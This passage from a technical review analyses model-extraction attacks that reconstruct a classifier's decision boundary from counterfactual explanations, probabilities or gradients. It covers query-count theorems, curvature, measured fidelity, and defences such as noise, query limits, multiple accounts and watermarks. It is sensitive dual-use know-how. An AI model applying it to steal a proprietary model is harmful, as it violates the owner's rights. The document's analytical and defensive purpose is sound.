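Those attacks also usually did better with counterfactuals from a heuristic generator than with exactly optimal ones. Khouna and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the heuristic points, which need not lie next to a boundary. Overshooting the boundary therefore does not always hurt the attacker. Optimal counterfactuals are most useful to an attack that exploits their optimality, as the tree attack does.

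### Evidence from ordinary training

These examples do not rule out a link between the Lipschitz constant and extraction difficulty in the networks that people normally train. If training produces more convoluted boundaries in steeper networks, the constant could predict extraction difficulty without causing it.

Béthune and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They trained networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and multiplied the logits by τ before calculating the loss, which has the same effect as allowing a constant of τ. In a toy example, each class had a large cluster with 90% of its points and a small one with 10%. The network fitted the small clusters when τ was high and treated them as noise when τ was low. With a low τ, the output can barely rise above 0.5 inside a small region, so including that region hardly reduces the training loss.

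The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with networks trained on between 2% and 100% of the training images. At low values of τ, accuracy on new images was close to accuracy on the training images, but both stopped improving at a moderate level. At higher values, the networks fitted their training images better but needed more of them before accuracy on new images caught up. An unconstrained network had a large gap between the two accuracies. These results fit the idea that a larger constant lets the boundary bend around individual images. However, the experiment measured accuracy rather than the boundary's shape, and it did not test extraction.

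Other evidence suggests that the Lipschitz constant can change a great deal while the boundary changes little. Béthune and colleagues prove that the constant of any unconstrained network must grow without limit if training drives the cross-entropy towards zero, as it does in the one-input classifier without a penalty. When they trained an unconstrained network on images of handwritten digits, the spectral norm of its weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while its accuracy on new images stayed at around 99%. Most of that growth may have been rescaling, which would leave the boundary unchanged, although steady accuracy does not prove that the boundary stayed the same.

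Khromov and Singh found that the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant grew 40-fold during training even in a network with 65,536 hidden units. Two networks that differ only in how long they trained can therefore have very different constants but nearly the same decision boundary.

Wrong labels in the training data complicate the link further. In *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), the Lipschitz constant fell steadily as the share of randomly relabelled examples rose from 0 to 1. With two classes, a simple calculation accounts for this. If the true probability of approval is p and a share ε of the labels is replaced at random, the probability that a network should learn is

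(1 − ε) × p + ε/2

This equals 0.5 exactly where p does. Replacing half of the labels makes the output half as steep but leaves the boundary in the same place. Label noise can thus act like rescaling the logits.

A network with enough capacity may memorise wrong labels, and its boundary then has to bend around the mislabelled points. Khromov and Singh report that the effect of label noise on smoothness depends on the network's capacity and on memorisation. If the boundary became more convoluted while the constant fell, ranking targets by their constant would put them in the wrong order of extraction difficulty. Checking this would require measuring the boundary itself, since a lower constant could accompany either a simpler or a more convoluted boundary.

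## How the shape of the boundary sets the number of queries

Rescaling a classifier's output changes its Lipschitz constant but not the curvature or area of its boundary. When a service returns closest counterfactuals, the boundary's curvature and area and the number of input features largely determine how many queries an attacker needs to reconstruct the boundary.

### The tangent plane at a counterfactual

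If a ball centered at a queried input x just reaches the closest counterfactual w, no part of the boundary can lie inside the ball, because that part would be closer to x than w is. The boundary therefore touches the ball at w without entering it, so the two share a tangent plane there (a tangent line if inputs have two features). The ball's radius at w is perpendicular to this plane, so the line from x to w is perpendicular to the boundary. This is Lemma 3.1 in Dissanayake and Dutta.

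The tangent plane consists of all points z for which

(x − w) · (z − w) = 0

This plane is the entire boundary of the bank's linear model, but it approximates a curved boundary accurately only near w. The answer also gives the class of every input inside the ball. For the refused applicant with income 0.3 and debt 0.6, the ball is a disc of radius 0.2 that covers about an eighth of the square, and the bank refuses everyone in it.

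The lemma can fail if the counterfactual lies on the edge of the input space. For an applicant with income 1 and debt 1, the perpendicular to the bank's line meets it at income 1.06, outside the square, so the closest counterfactual is (1, 0.875), straight below the applicant. An attacker who applied the lemma would draw a horizontal boundary at debt 0.875. The attacker can easily avoid this mistake by discarding the direction whenever a feature of the counterfactual is at its minimum or maximum.

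### Linear targets and the choice of distance

The right angle also depends on using Euclidean distance. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, February 2026) shows how other distances affect the number of queries needed to extract a linear model exactly. Its bounds vary with the type of distance and counterfactual, not with the model class.

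| Counterfactuals | Queries needed for a linear model |
|---|---|
| Closest under a differentiable distance, such as the Euclidean | One |
| Closest under a polyhedral distance, such as the sum of absolute changes | Grows linearly with the number of features |
| Robust, under a polyhedral distance | Twice as many as without robustness |

The bank's model shows why a polyhedral distance reveals less. If the service minimises the sum of the absolute changes, it changes only the feature with the largest weight, which is debt. The applicant at (0.3, 0.6) receives the counterfactual (0.3, 0.35), and one at (0.8, 0.9) receives (0.8, 0.725). Both changes are straight down, so neither reveals the boundary's slope, and the attacker needs both points to draw the line. With ten features, ten such points in general position determine the boundary.

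A robust counterfactual remains valid if the applicant ends up slightly off target, because all the points close to it are also on the approved side. It therefore lies some distance past the boundary, and a set of robust counterfactuals can trace a plane parallel to the boundary instead of the boundary itself.

Otto and colleagues assume exact counterfactuals and allow any real number as an input, so the problem at the edge of the square does not arise. Their results also hold for logistic regression, because applying the sigmoid to a linear score does not move the decision boundary. Their bounds contain no Lipschitz constant.

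### Enclosing a convex region

If the approved region is convex, it lies on one side of each tangent plane. The attacker can therefore build a surrogate that refuses everything on the other side of any plane and approves the rest. The surrogate's only errors are approvals of people the target refuses, who lie in the gaps between the planes and the curved boundary.

Suppose the target approves every input within 0.4 of the centre of the square, and the attacker obtains counterfactuals evenly spaced around the disc of approved inputs. The tangent lines at these points form a polygon that encloses the disc.

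| Tangent lines | Area of the polygon | Area wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5199 | 0.0172 |
| 20 | 0.5068 | 0.0042 |
| 40 | 0.5037 | 0.0010 |

Doubling the number of lines divides the error by about four. The attacker can also calculate an upper limit on the error without knowing the true boundary. Because the region is convex, it must contain the polygon whose corners are the counterfactuals. With ten counterfactuals, this inner polygon has an area of 0.4702, so the attacker is unsure about at most 5% of the square. The actual error is 1.7%.

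Dissanayake and Dutta generalise this to any number of features in Theorem 3.2. For a convex approved region with a twice continuously differentiable boundary, random counterfactuals and an evenly spread reference set, the expected share of disagreements is of order

n^(−2/(d−1))

when the number n of tangent planes is large. Each plane requires a refused query, so if the target refuses half of the inputs, n planes take about 2n random queries.

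The exponent follows from the boundary's dimension and curvature. The boundary has d − 1 dimensions, so n points spread over it are about n^(−1/(d−1)) apart. The gap between a curved surface and its tangent plane grows with the square of the distance from the point of contact, so it scales as n^(−2/(d−1)). With two features this is 1/n², which matches the disc.

Halving the error therefore multiplies the number of planes by 2^((d−1)/2).

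| Features | Example | Factor needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | | 2 |
| 10 | HELOC, as used in the experiments | 23 |
| 14 | Adult Income | 91 |
| 20 | COMPAS | 724 |
| 23 | HELOC with all its features | 2,048 |

With ten features, if 100 tangent planes gave an error of 4%, reducing the error to 2% would take about 2,300 planes, and reducing it to 1% would take about 51,000. The target's Lipschitz constant does not affect the factors by which the number of planes grows.

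The theorem assumes a convex approved region with a smoothly curved boundary. Dissanayake and Dutta note that few models have convex approved regions, though input-convex neural networks do by design. A ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces instead of a smooth curve. If the region is convex, one counterfactual per piece is enough to recover it exactly, so the number of pieces matters more than the exponent. If there are very many small pieces, the boundary still looks curved at the spacing that a few hundred queries can achieve, so the smooth theory may be a reasonable guide at first.

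### Curvature and the placement of counterfactuals

Theorem 3.2 uses a result from *Approximation of smooth convex bodies by random circumscribed polytopes* (Böröczky and Reitzner, 2004), which calculates the expected volume of the shape that random tangent planes enclose, including for bodies whose curvature is zero in places. The number of features determines how fast the error falls, and the boundary's curvature and the positions of the counterfactuals determine the constant factor in the error.

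At a small distance h from the point where a tangent line touches the boundary, the gap between the line and the boundary is about h²/(2r), where r is the radius of the circle that fits the curve at that point. For the disc of radius 0.4, the gap at a distance of 0.1 is about 0.0125. The curvature is 1/r, so doubling the curvature doubles the gap.

A surface can bend by different amounts in different directions, so it has d − 1 principal curvatures. Write G for their product and q for the density of counterfactuals on the boundary, so that a small patch of area A receives about n × q × A of them. The patch then contributes an error proportional to

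A × G^(1/(d−1)) × (n × q)^(−2/(d−1))

The factor G^(1/(d−1)) is the geometric mean of the principal curvatures. Where the boundary is flat in even one direction, this mean is zero and the error falls faster than the usual rate. If the boundary bends twice as much everywhere but has the same area and density of counterfactuals, the error doubles. Keeping the error the same then takes 2^((d−1)/2) times as many planes, or about 23 times as many with ten features.

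The placement of counterfactuals matters because an area with few of them has large gaps. On the disc, tangent lines at uniformly random points leave about six times the error of the same number of evenly spaced lines, so an attacker would need about 2.4 times as many random lines to get the same error. Even spacing is not the best choice when the curvature varies. *Approximation of smooth convex bodies by random polytopes* (2017) gives a related result for polytopes built from random corner points instead of tangent planes. The best method there is to choose the points according to curvature, with more of them where the surface bends sharply.

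### Convex refused regions

If the target instead refuses inputs inside the disc and approves those outside, each closest counterfactual still gives a tangent line, but the lines now enclose the refused region. Dissanayake and Dutta point out that this case generally needs denser queries.

Moving points from inside a disc to the nearest points on its boundary spreads them apart. For two queries 0.05 apart, each 0.1 from the boundary of a disc of radius 0.4, the closest boundary points are 0.04 apart if the queries lie outside the disc and 0.067 apart if they lie inside. If the queries are nearer the centre, 0.3 from the boundary, the closest boundary points are 0.2 apart.

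More features make the difference much larger. Suppose the boundary is the surface of a ball of radius 0.4 in ten dimensions. At a distance of 0.1 outside the ball, the points whose nearest boundary point lies in a given small patch cover about 7.5 times the patch's area. At the same distance inside, they cover only 0.075 times its area. Evenly spread queries at that distance therefore produce about 100 times as many counterfactuals per patch from outside as from inside.

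A refused region of this kind also tends to receive the fewest counterfactuals where the attacker needs them most. In two dimensions, consider all queries within a distance t of the boundary. Per unit of boundary length, the area that they fill is

- t + t²/(2r) if the approved region is convex
- t − t²/(2r) if the refused region is convex

Suppose the boundary is an ellipse 0.8 long and 0.4 wide. Its radius of curvature r is 0.1 at the pointed ends and 0.8 at the middle of the long sides. If the approved region is inside the ellipse, queries up to 0.1 from the boundary produce about 40% more counterfactuals per unit of length at the ends than at the sides. If the refused region is inside, the ends receive about half as many per unit of length as the sides.

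Most boundaries are neither convex nor concave throughout. On such a boundary, a tangent plane at one bulge can cut through another part of the approved region, so the attacker cannot just intersect all the half-spaces. Each plane is reliable only near its counterfactual. Dissanayake and Dutta say that a similar guarantee is much harder to derive for this general case.

### Boundary area

Theorem 3.6 needs no assumptions about convexity because it uses a grid of cells, but the attacker needs a counterfactual in every cell the boundary crosses. Dissanayake and Dutta remark that the number of these cells, k, grows roughly with the boundary's area.

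By itself, k has only a logarithmic effect on the number of queries, but a larger k usually also makes the smallest region smaller. Each boundary cell's region consists of the refused inputs that are closer to it than to any other cell. If the refused inputs have total volume V, the k regions have an average volume of at most V/k, and the smallest region cannot be larger than the average.

The bank's line crosses 14 cells of side 0.1, and the bank refuses half of the square. Even if the 14 regions were equal in size, the formula would give 155 queries for a 95% chance of reaching every cell. A more winding boundary that crossed 28 cells, with the same refused area, would need 352. Doubling the boundary's length slightly more than doubles the number of queries, and unequal regions increase that number further.

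The number of features has a far larger effect than the boundary's area. With ten features, a flat boundary parallel to one face of the cube crosses a billion cells of side 0.1. Doubling the boundary's area raises the count to two billion, while adding an eleventh feature raises it to ten billion.

### Measured rates

Dissanayake and Dutta tested Theorem 3.2 on targets with a spherical boundary, which is known to be hard to approximate with flat planes. The sphere had radius 1 and was centred at the corner of the cube where every feature is 1. They built surrogates from tangent planes for several numbers of features, and the error fell faster than the predicted rate of n^(−2/(d−1)).

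This is consistent with the theorem, which describes the behavior for large n. At the start, each plane can remove a large part of the cube. With ten features, the approved part of this sphere fills only 0.25% of the cube. By a normal approximation, a typical first query gives a tangent plane that removes about 90% of the cube, and a second removes about half of what remains. At the large-n rate, doubling the number of planes would give a reduction of only 14%. The early part of the curve is therefore much steeper than the theorem's rate, which matters to an attacker who can make only a few hundred queries.

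The error also fell faster than predicted in two of the experiments with trained networks, those on Adult Income and HELOC. The table shows how disagreement on evenly spread inputs changed when queries doubled from 100 to 200, for Clamping and surrogates with the target's architecture.

| Dataset | Disagreement at 100 queries | Disagreement at 200 queries | Measured reduction | Reduction at the predicted rate |
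|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 19% | 13% | 32% | 10% |
| HELOC | 8% | 5% | 38% | 14% |

These results are encouraging for an attacker, but they do not test the theorem. The targets' approved regions need not be convex, and the surrogates were neural networks, not intersections of half-spaces. A network can also apply a pattern it finds in one part of the input space to another part, which separate tangent planes cannot do. Dissanayake and Dutta shifted the theoretical and measured curves to make them easier to compare, so the plots show how fast the error falls but not how many queries the theorem would require for a given error.

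### Level sets of smooth functions

A decision boundary is a level set, meaning the set of inputs at which a function takes a particular value. *The Sample Complexity of Level Set Approximation* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2020) studies how many queries it takes to approximate one when each query returns the function's exact value. The algorithm has to return a set that contains the entire level set and on which the function is always within ε of the chosen value.

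This work assumes smoothness of the function rather than of the boundary. For functions with a fixed Lipschitz constant, the worst-case number of queries is of order 1/ε^d. If the gradient is also Lipschitz, so that the slope cannot change abruptly, the order falls to 1/ε^(d/2). For convex functions with such a gradient, it is 1/ε^((d−1)/2), provided that the level is clearly above the function's minimum and the level set stays away from the cube's edges.

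The algorithm for Lipschitz functions divides the input space into small cubes and queries the centre of each. It discards a cube if the value at the centre is too far from the chosen level for the function to reach that level anywhere inside. It then divides the remaining cubes again.

The worst case is a function that equals the chosen level everywhere except possibly on a small bump of height 2ε. If the function has Lipschitz constant c, with distance measured as the largest change in any one feature, the bump can fit inside a cube of side 4ε/c. An algorithm cannot detect the bump without querying inside that cube, so it needs about (c/(4ε))^d queries to check every possible place, where d is the number of features. With two features, a c of 2.5 and an ε of 0.05, that is about 156 queries. Halving c to 1.25 reduces the number to about 39. With ten features, halving c divides the number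 of queries by 1,024.

Here, a smaller Lipschitz constant does make the task easier. But ε measures error in the function's output, so dividing both the function and ε by 10 leaves the number of queries unchanged.

A function that is close to the chosen level everywhere is also an unusual classifier. Suppose instead that the output changes by at least s per unit of distance near the boundary. Only cubes within a distance proportional to c/s of the boundary, relative to their own size, can survive. For cubes of side h, their number is roughly proportional to

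(c/s) × boundary area / h^(d−1)

A target that is nearly flat at its boundary but steep elsewhere has a large c/s and is harder to search. Even for a smooth function, though, the boundary's dimension still matters. Bachoc and colleagues prove that, for any continuous function and any level strictly between its minimum and maximum, the number of points that fit on the level set while spaced more than r apart grows at least as fast as 1/r^(d−1) as r shrinks.

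### Active learning of smooth boundaries

In active learning, the learner chooses each input after seeing the earlier labels, as an attacker can. Castro and Nowak, in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, assume that the boundary is the graph of a function g. For example, a lender might approve an applicant whenever debt is at most g(income). The order of smoothness, α, describes how well simple functions fit g over short distances. If α is 2, the boundary at a distance h from a point stays within a constant times h² of the tangent plane at that point.

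Their strategy places a grid of parallel lines through the input space, searches along each line for the point where the label changes, and interpolates between these points. The search along two edges of the square, which found the bank's line in 18 queries, is the simplest version of this strategy. *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (2017) describes a later method that achieves the optimal rate without being given the order of smoothness.

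Castro and Nowak show that the learner's excess error, meaning the extra mistakes compared with the best possible classifier, can fall no faster in the worst case than

n^(−κ/(2κ + ρ − 2)), where ρ = (d − 1)/α

Their strategy reaches this rate up to a logarithmic factor. κ describes how sharply the probability of receiving a given label crosses 0.5 at the boundary. If the target always returns its predicted class, a given input always gets the same label and κ is 1, even if the target's output probability crosses 0.5 gradually. The rate then simplifies to n^(−α/(d−1)). For α = 2, this is n^(−2/(d−1)), the same as in Theorem 3.2.

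So an attacker who can choose inputs freely gets the same exponent from class labels alone as from random closest counterfactuals and their tangent planes. A counterfactual replaces the search along each line, which took seven labels per crossing in the bank example. This cuts the query count substantially, but the count still grows exponentially with the number of features.

The next table compares the rates. "Error" means the error in the function's output for the level-set results, and the share of inputs on which the surrogate and target disagree for the others.

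| Setting | What is smooth | Factor needed to halve the error, ten features |
|---|---|---|
| Exact values, Lipschitz function | Function | 1,024 |
| Exact values, Lipschitz gradient | Function | 32 |
| Exact values, convex function with Lipschitz gradient | Function | 23 |
| Labels at random inputs, α = 2 | Boundary | 45 |
| Labels at chosen inputs, α = 2 | Boundary | 23 |
| Random closest counterfactuals, convex approved region | Boundary | 23 |

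In these rates, a "smoother" function or boundary has a higher order of smoothness, not necessarily a smaller Lipschitz constant. *Plug-in Approach to Active Learning* (2011) gives a lower bound for noisy labels when the label probability, as a function of the inputs, has order of smoothness β. Any Lipschitz function has β = 1, whether its constant is 1 or 100. If the label probability also crosses one half at a steady slope, the bound on the excess error is n^(−2/(d+1)). Castro and Nowak's formula gives the same rate for a boundary with α = 1 and κ = 2. The Lipschitz constant can change the factor in front of such a rate, but not how quickly the error falls as the attacker sends more queries.

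## How the answers a service returns change the role of smoothness

Some services return probabilities or gradients as well as classes and counterfactuals. If these answers are exact, an attacker can extract the bank's linear model with very few queries, however steep the model's output is. If the service rounds its answers or adds noise, the steepness affects how precisely the attacker can locate the boundary from them.

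| Answer to each query | What one answer gives | Queries needed to find the bank's line |
|---|---|---|
| Class only | The applicant's side of the line | 18, to within about 0.01 |
| Exact probability | One equation for the two weights and the constant | 3 |
| Exact probability and gradient | Both weights and the constant | 1 |
| Closest counterfactual, refusals only | A point on the line and the line's direction | 1, if the bank refuses that applicant |
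| Closest counterfactual, both classes | A point on the line and the line's direction | 1 |

### Classes and probabilities

If the attacker knows that the model is linear, a few class labels can determine the class of many other inputs, and Otto and colleagues work out exactly which ones. Suppose the bank refuses the applicant at income 0.3 and debt 0.6 and approves one at (0.6, 0.3). It must then also refuse an applicant at (0.1, 0.8), which lies on the line through these two points, beyond the refused one. If the bank approved that applicant, the refused point would lie between two approved ones, which is impossible for a linear model. This reasoning uses only classes, so the steepness of the model's output makes no difference.

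An exact probability p also gives the logit, which is ln(p/(1 − p)). For an applicant with no income and no debt, the bank's model returns 0.731, so the logit is 1, which is the model's constant term. At income 1 and debt 0 the logit is 7, so the weight of income is 6. At income 0 and debt 1 it is −7, so the weight of debt is −8. A linear model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough. Multiplying the logit by 10 would not change the number of queries needed.

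Rounding makes the classifier's steepness matter. Suppose the service rounds probabilities to two decimal places, and the attacker already knows the slope of the logit. The refused applicant at (0.3, 0.6) is 0.2 from the boundary. The last column shows what the attacker can infer about that distance.

| Logit multiplied by | Exact probability | Rounded probability | Possible distance to the boundary |
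|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4502 | 0.45 | 0.180 to 0.221 |
| 1 | 0.1192 | 0.12 | 0.195 to 0.204 |
| 10 | 0.000000002 | 0.00 | More than 0.053 |

An attacker can locate the boundary less precisely from the flattest version than from the original, because a change of 0.01 in the flattest version's probability covers a greater distance. The steepest version gives little more than the class far from the boundary, but it is the most precise close to it. For an applicant 0.01 away, its rounded probability narrows the distance to a range of about 0.0005, compared with 0.004 for the original. A moderately smooth target therefore helps an attacker who starts far from the boundary, while a steep one helps an attacker who has already come close, for example by repeated halving.

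### Gradients

The gradient lists how fast the output changes with each feature. Services offer it as an explanation because it shows which features matter most, such as the parts of an image that led to a decision. The gradient of the bank's logit is (6, −8) everywhere, so a single answer contains both weights.

Together with the logit, the gradient also gives the closest counterfactual of a linear model. Write f(x) for the logit and g for its gradient. The closest point on the boundary is

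x − f(x) × g / ‖g‖²

For the applicant at (0.3, 0.6), the logit is −2 and ‖g‖² is 100, so the formula gives (0.3, 0.6) + 2 × (6, −8)/100 = (0.42, 0.44). This is the counterfactual the bank would have returned.

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In such a network, the gradient is a sum of contributions from the hidden units that are on. If one unit switches on between two queries, the gradient changes by that unit's incoming weights multiplied by its output weight. The change therefore gives all the incoming weights at once, apart from a common factor.

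According to *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that use explanations, Milli and colleagues' method needs on the order of h log h gradient queries for a network with h hidden units, under an assumption about the units' independence. With labels alone, at least on the order of d × h queries are needed, where d is the number of inputs. For 784 pixels and 100 hidden units, h log₂ h is about 660 and d × h is 78,400, although both formulas leave out constant factors.

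In the experiments, a surrogate needed 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries, to reach 95% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For two larger image classifiers, reaching a lower accuracy took about a tenth as many gradient queries as label queries. These figures measure accuracy rather than fidelity, so they do not show how closely the surrogates reproduced the targets' boundaries.

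If a service returns probabilities but not gradients, an attacker can estimate a gradient by changing one feature at a time and comparing the probabilities. This takes d + 1 queries for an input with d features, or 785 for an MNIST image, which helps explain why a model is much easier to extract when the service returns gradients.

The number h log h does not depend on the Lipschitz constant, but steepness can again matter when the service rounds the gradients it returns. The gradient of the probability p is the gradient of the logit multiplied by p(1 − p), which is tiny wherever the model is confident. For the refused applicant, the gradient's length is 1.05 in the bank's original model and 0.0000002 if the logit is ten times as steep. A service that rounds to three decimals would return zeros for the steeper model.

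On a network with a curved boundary, the formula for the closest counterfactual is only approximate. It works well if the gradient changes little between the query and the boundary. A small Lipschitz constant is neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

### Scores that approximate the distance to the boundary

Smoothness can help an attacker when a network's score approximates the signed distance to the boundary. Béthune and colleagues used this function to show that a constant of 1 permits any boundary. Wherever it is differentiable, its gradient has length 1 and points straight away from or towards the boundary. The formula for the closest counterfactual therefore becomes

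x − f(x) × g

and is exact even if the boundary is curved. A single query that returns the score and its gradient is then as useful as one that returns the closest counterfactual.

A trained network only approximates this distance, but if its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, the score's absolute value never exceeds the true distance. This is because the score is zero at the boundary and cannot change by more than 1 per unit of distance. An attacker who moves by the score's absolute value therefore cannot cross the boundary. For example, if the score rises by 0.8 per unit of distance from the boundary, it is 0.16 at a distance of 0.2. A step of 0.16 towards the boundary leaves the attacker 0.04 away, and a second query and step leave them 0.008 away.

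The attack is fast only if the slope is close to 1 along the whole path, so a small constant is not enough. If the bank multiplied its logit by 0.01, the constant would be 0.1, but the score at a distance of 0.2 from the boundary would be only 0.02. A step equal to the score would then cover a tenth of the distance. If the service returns only classes, the attacker cannot use the score.

### Counterfactuals for one class or both

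For linear models, Corollary 3.8 in Dissanayake and Dutta shows that one query recovers the boundary with certainty if the service returns closest counterfactuals for both classes. If it returns them only for refused inputs, n queries recover the boundary with probability 1 − (1 − v)^n, as given earlier, where v is the refused share of the input space.

| Share of the input space refused | Random queries for a 95% chance |
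|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The attacker can do better by choosing an applicant whom the bank will probably refuse, such as one with no income and the largest possible debt. The Lipschitz constant does not affect v in either case, because v depends only on where the boundary lies.

When a service returns counterfactuals for both classes, a larger region of inputs leads to each part of a neural network's boundary. In the earlier example with 20 boundary cells, the smallest region filled 1% of the square, and the formula gave 597 as the number of queries needed. If counterfactuals for approved applicants doubled that region to 2%, the number would fall to 297.

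If the service returns counterfactuals for both classes, the attacker can also correct for those that overshoot the boundary. Suppose the service looks for the nearest point at which the new class has a probability of 0.6. For the bank's model, this point is (0.444, 0.408), which is 0.04 past the boundary. If the attacker sends it back as a query, the service returns (0.396, 0.472), which is 0.04 from the boundary on the refused side. The midpoint of these two counterfactuals, (0.42, 0.44), is exactly on the boundary. Wang and colleagues prove that one such pair is enough to extract any linear model with two classes.

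Dividing the bank's logit by 10 would increase the overshoot to 0.41 but leave the midpoint unchanged. For linear models, using counterfactuals for both classes therefore removes the effect of steepness. On a curved boundary, the two overshoots may not cancel exactly.

Wang and colleagues also explain that the overshoot is usually small for neural networks because the output becomes steeper around the boundary as training continues. When the logit's slope is 100, the counterfactual lies only 0.022 past the boundary even if the service requires a probability of 0.9.

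### Measured gains from counterfactuals

The first attacks of this kind, in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, used counterfactuals for both classes. The table compares the fidelity of their surrogates after 250 queries with that of surrogates trained on labels alone. Both kinds of surrogate have the target's architecture.

| Dataset | With counterfactuals, 250 queries | Labels only | Number of label queries |
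|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 92% | 81% | 8,059 |
| COMPAS | 91% | 71% | 1,192 |
| DCCC | 98% | 89% | 4,948 |

The comparison probably exaggerates the gain. The label-only surrogates were 76% accurate on Adult Income and 78% accurate on DCCC. Dissanayake and Dutta report that the larger class makes up the same percentages of the records in these datasets, so a surrogate that put everyone in the larger class would have done about as well. On COMPAS, the label-only surrogate's fidelity rose from 71% to 85% when the attacker tried several other architectures, so the lower figure reflects the choice of surrogate more than the labels.

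Aïvodji and colleagues mention that adding a counterfactual for every query balances the two classes. Some of the improvement may come from this balance rather than from the counterfactuals' closeness to the boundary. An attacker who has only labels could also balance the classes by giving more weight to the rarer one.

Fidelity also depended on how the attacker chose queries. With 1,000 queries on Adult Income, it was 94% to 95% for an attacker who had records from the same source as the training data, about 93% for one who knew only how common each feature value was, and 84% to 86% for one who chose inputs at random.

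DualCF, the method of Wang and colleagues, had the highest fidelity on all five of their datasets when queries were few, and the gap narrowed as queries increased. Dissanayake and Dutta compared a variant, DualCFX, which also trains on the original queries, with their own attack, Counterfactual Clamping. The table gives fidelity in per cent with 200 queries and a surrogate with the same architecture as the target.

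| Dataset | Reference set | Ordinary labels, both classes | DualCFX, both classes | Clamping, refusals only | Clamping, both classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCCC | held-out records | 96 | 99 | 98 | 99 |
| DCCC | evenly spread | 90 | 96 | 95 | 98 |
| HELOC | held-out records | 96 | 98 | 92 | 98 |
| HELOC | evenly spread | 93 | 98 | 89 | 99 |

On HELOC, withholding counterfactuals from approved applicants reduced Clamping's fidelity by 6 points on held-out records and 10 points on evenly spread inputs. But the methods had different amounts of training data. If the target rejects half of 200 queried applicants and returns counterfactuals only for those rejections, there are 300 training points. DualCFX and Clamping with counterfactuals for both classes have 600, because they also use the counterfactuals of the counterfactuals.

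The results with 100 queries allow a fairer comparison because clamping for both classes then also has 300 training points. It still reached 98% fidelity on HELOC with either reference set, so the extra fidelity does not come from the number of training points alone. However, 200 of these 300 points are counterfactuals, compared with 100 when only refused applicants receive them.

DualCFX was less reliable when the surrogate had an extra layer. With 200 HELOC queries, its fidelity on held-out records was 92%, compared with 95% for ordinary labels and 97% for Clamping with the same data. None of these experiments varied the Lipschitz constant, so it is still untested for neural networks whether smoothness matters less when both classes receive counterfactuals.

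### Changing the counterfactuals

An owner who has to explain refusals can still choose which kind of counterfactual to give. Dissanayake and Dutta compared six kinds on HELOC, using a target with hidden layers of 20, 30 and 10 units and a surrogate with layers of 10 and 20. The table gives Clamping's fidelity in per cent.

| Counterfactual | Held-out, 100 queries | Held-out, 200 queries | Evenly spread, 200 queries |
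|---|---|---|---|
| Near-closest, Euclidean distance | 95 | 96 | 95 |
| Sparse, smallest sum of changes | 95 | 96 | 95 |
| Actionable, four features fixed | 94 | 95 | 94 |
| Nearest accepted record | 95 | 96 | 95 |
| Robust, from the ROAR method | 92 | 95 | 92 |
| Realistic, from C-CHVAE | 80 | 82 | 78 |

Sparse counterfactuals gave no protection here, although Otto and colleagues found that they make exact extraction of a linear model harder. The two results are compatible because the exact attack needs the boundary's direction, which sparse counterfactuals hide, while Clamping uses only the counterfactuals' positions.

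On held-out records, robust counterfactuals reduced fidelity by 3 points after 100 queries and by only 1 point after 200. They also require larger changes from applicants. If the bank required a distance of 0.05 between each counterfactual and the boundary, the applicant at (0.3, 0.6) would have to reach (0.45, 0.40), which means earning $15,000 more and owing $10,000 less, instead of earning $12,000 more and owing $8,000 less.

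An attacker who knows the required distance, as Otto and colleagues assume, can subtract it to locate the boundary. Otherwise, the attacker can query points between the applicant and the counterfactual, which are 0.25 apart. Halving that interval five times locates the boundary to within 0.01.

C-CHVAE's counterfactuals gave much lower fidelity, but an attacker might do better than 82% by ignoring them and training on the labels alone. The comparison has no label-only surrogate, so it does not show whether these counterfactuals helped the attacker. On evenly spread inputs, ordinary labels did better than Clamping with these counterfactuals, so an owner who judged the protection by Clamping's 78% would overestimate it.

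Dissanayake and Dutta's conference slides list noisy and robust counterfactuals as potential defences but report no test of noise. Otto and colleagues, writing in February 2026, leave defences to future work.

Noise would make the bank's advice less useful to applicants. Suppose the bank adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each feature of the closest counterfactual. Half of the suggested points would then fall on the refused side, and applicants who followed those suggestions exactly would be refused again. To make 95% of the suggestions valid, the bank would have to aim 0.08 past the boundary. The average applicant at (0.3, 0.6) would then have to make a change of about 0.28 instead of 0.2.

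The attacker can reduce the noise by averaging. The mean of 25 counterfactuals for nearly identical applicants has an error of about 0.01 per feature, not counting the deliberate margin. On a curved boundary, averaging works only over short stretches, so with noise, extraction would take more queries there. But however noisy the counterfactuals are, extraction is never harder than with exact labels alone.

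Noise of this kind moves the counterfactual by the same distance whether the target is smooth or steep, but the effect of noise added to a reported probability depends on the slope. An error of 0.02 in the probability shifts the estimated boundary by 0.008 if the slope is 2.5 and by 0.08 if it is 0.25. Adding noise to probabilities therefore protects a smooth target more than a steep one.

### Query limits and watermarks

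A limit on queries seems unlikely to inconvenience many honest users, except those who want to compare several loans or plans, because most applicants need only one or two explanations. But an attacker can open several accounts and divide the queries between them. With a limit of five per account, the 250 queries in Aïvodji and colleagues' experiments would take 50 accounts. Anthropic reported 24,000 fraudulent accounts, so this seems feasible on a large scale, although a lender that checks identities would make it harder.

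Monitoring for suspicious patterns has a similar weakness. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that their attack is hard to distinguish from ordinary use because it needs few queries and does not adapt them to earlier answers. An owner who set the detection threshold low enough to catch so few queries would probably also block some real applicants.

*Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) proposes that the owner hide a mark in the counterfactuals to detect surrogates trained on them, instead of degrading the explanations until they are useless to attackers. The mark does not make extraction harder, and Aïvodji and colleagues note that watermarks are ineffective if the attacker uses the copy only internally, where the owner cannot query it.

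## Whether robust models are easier to extract

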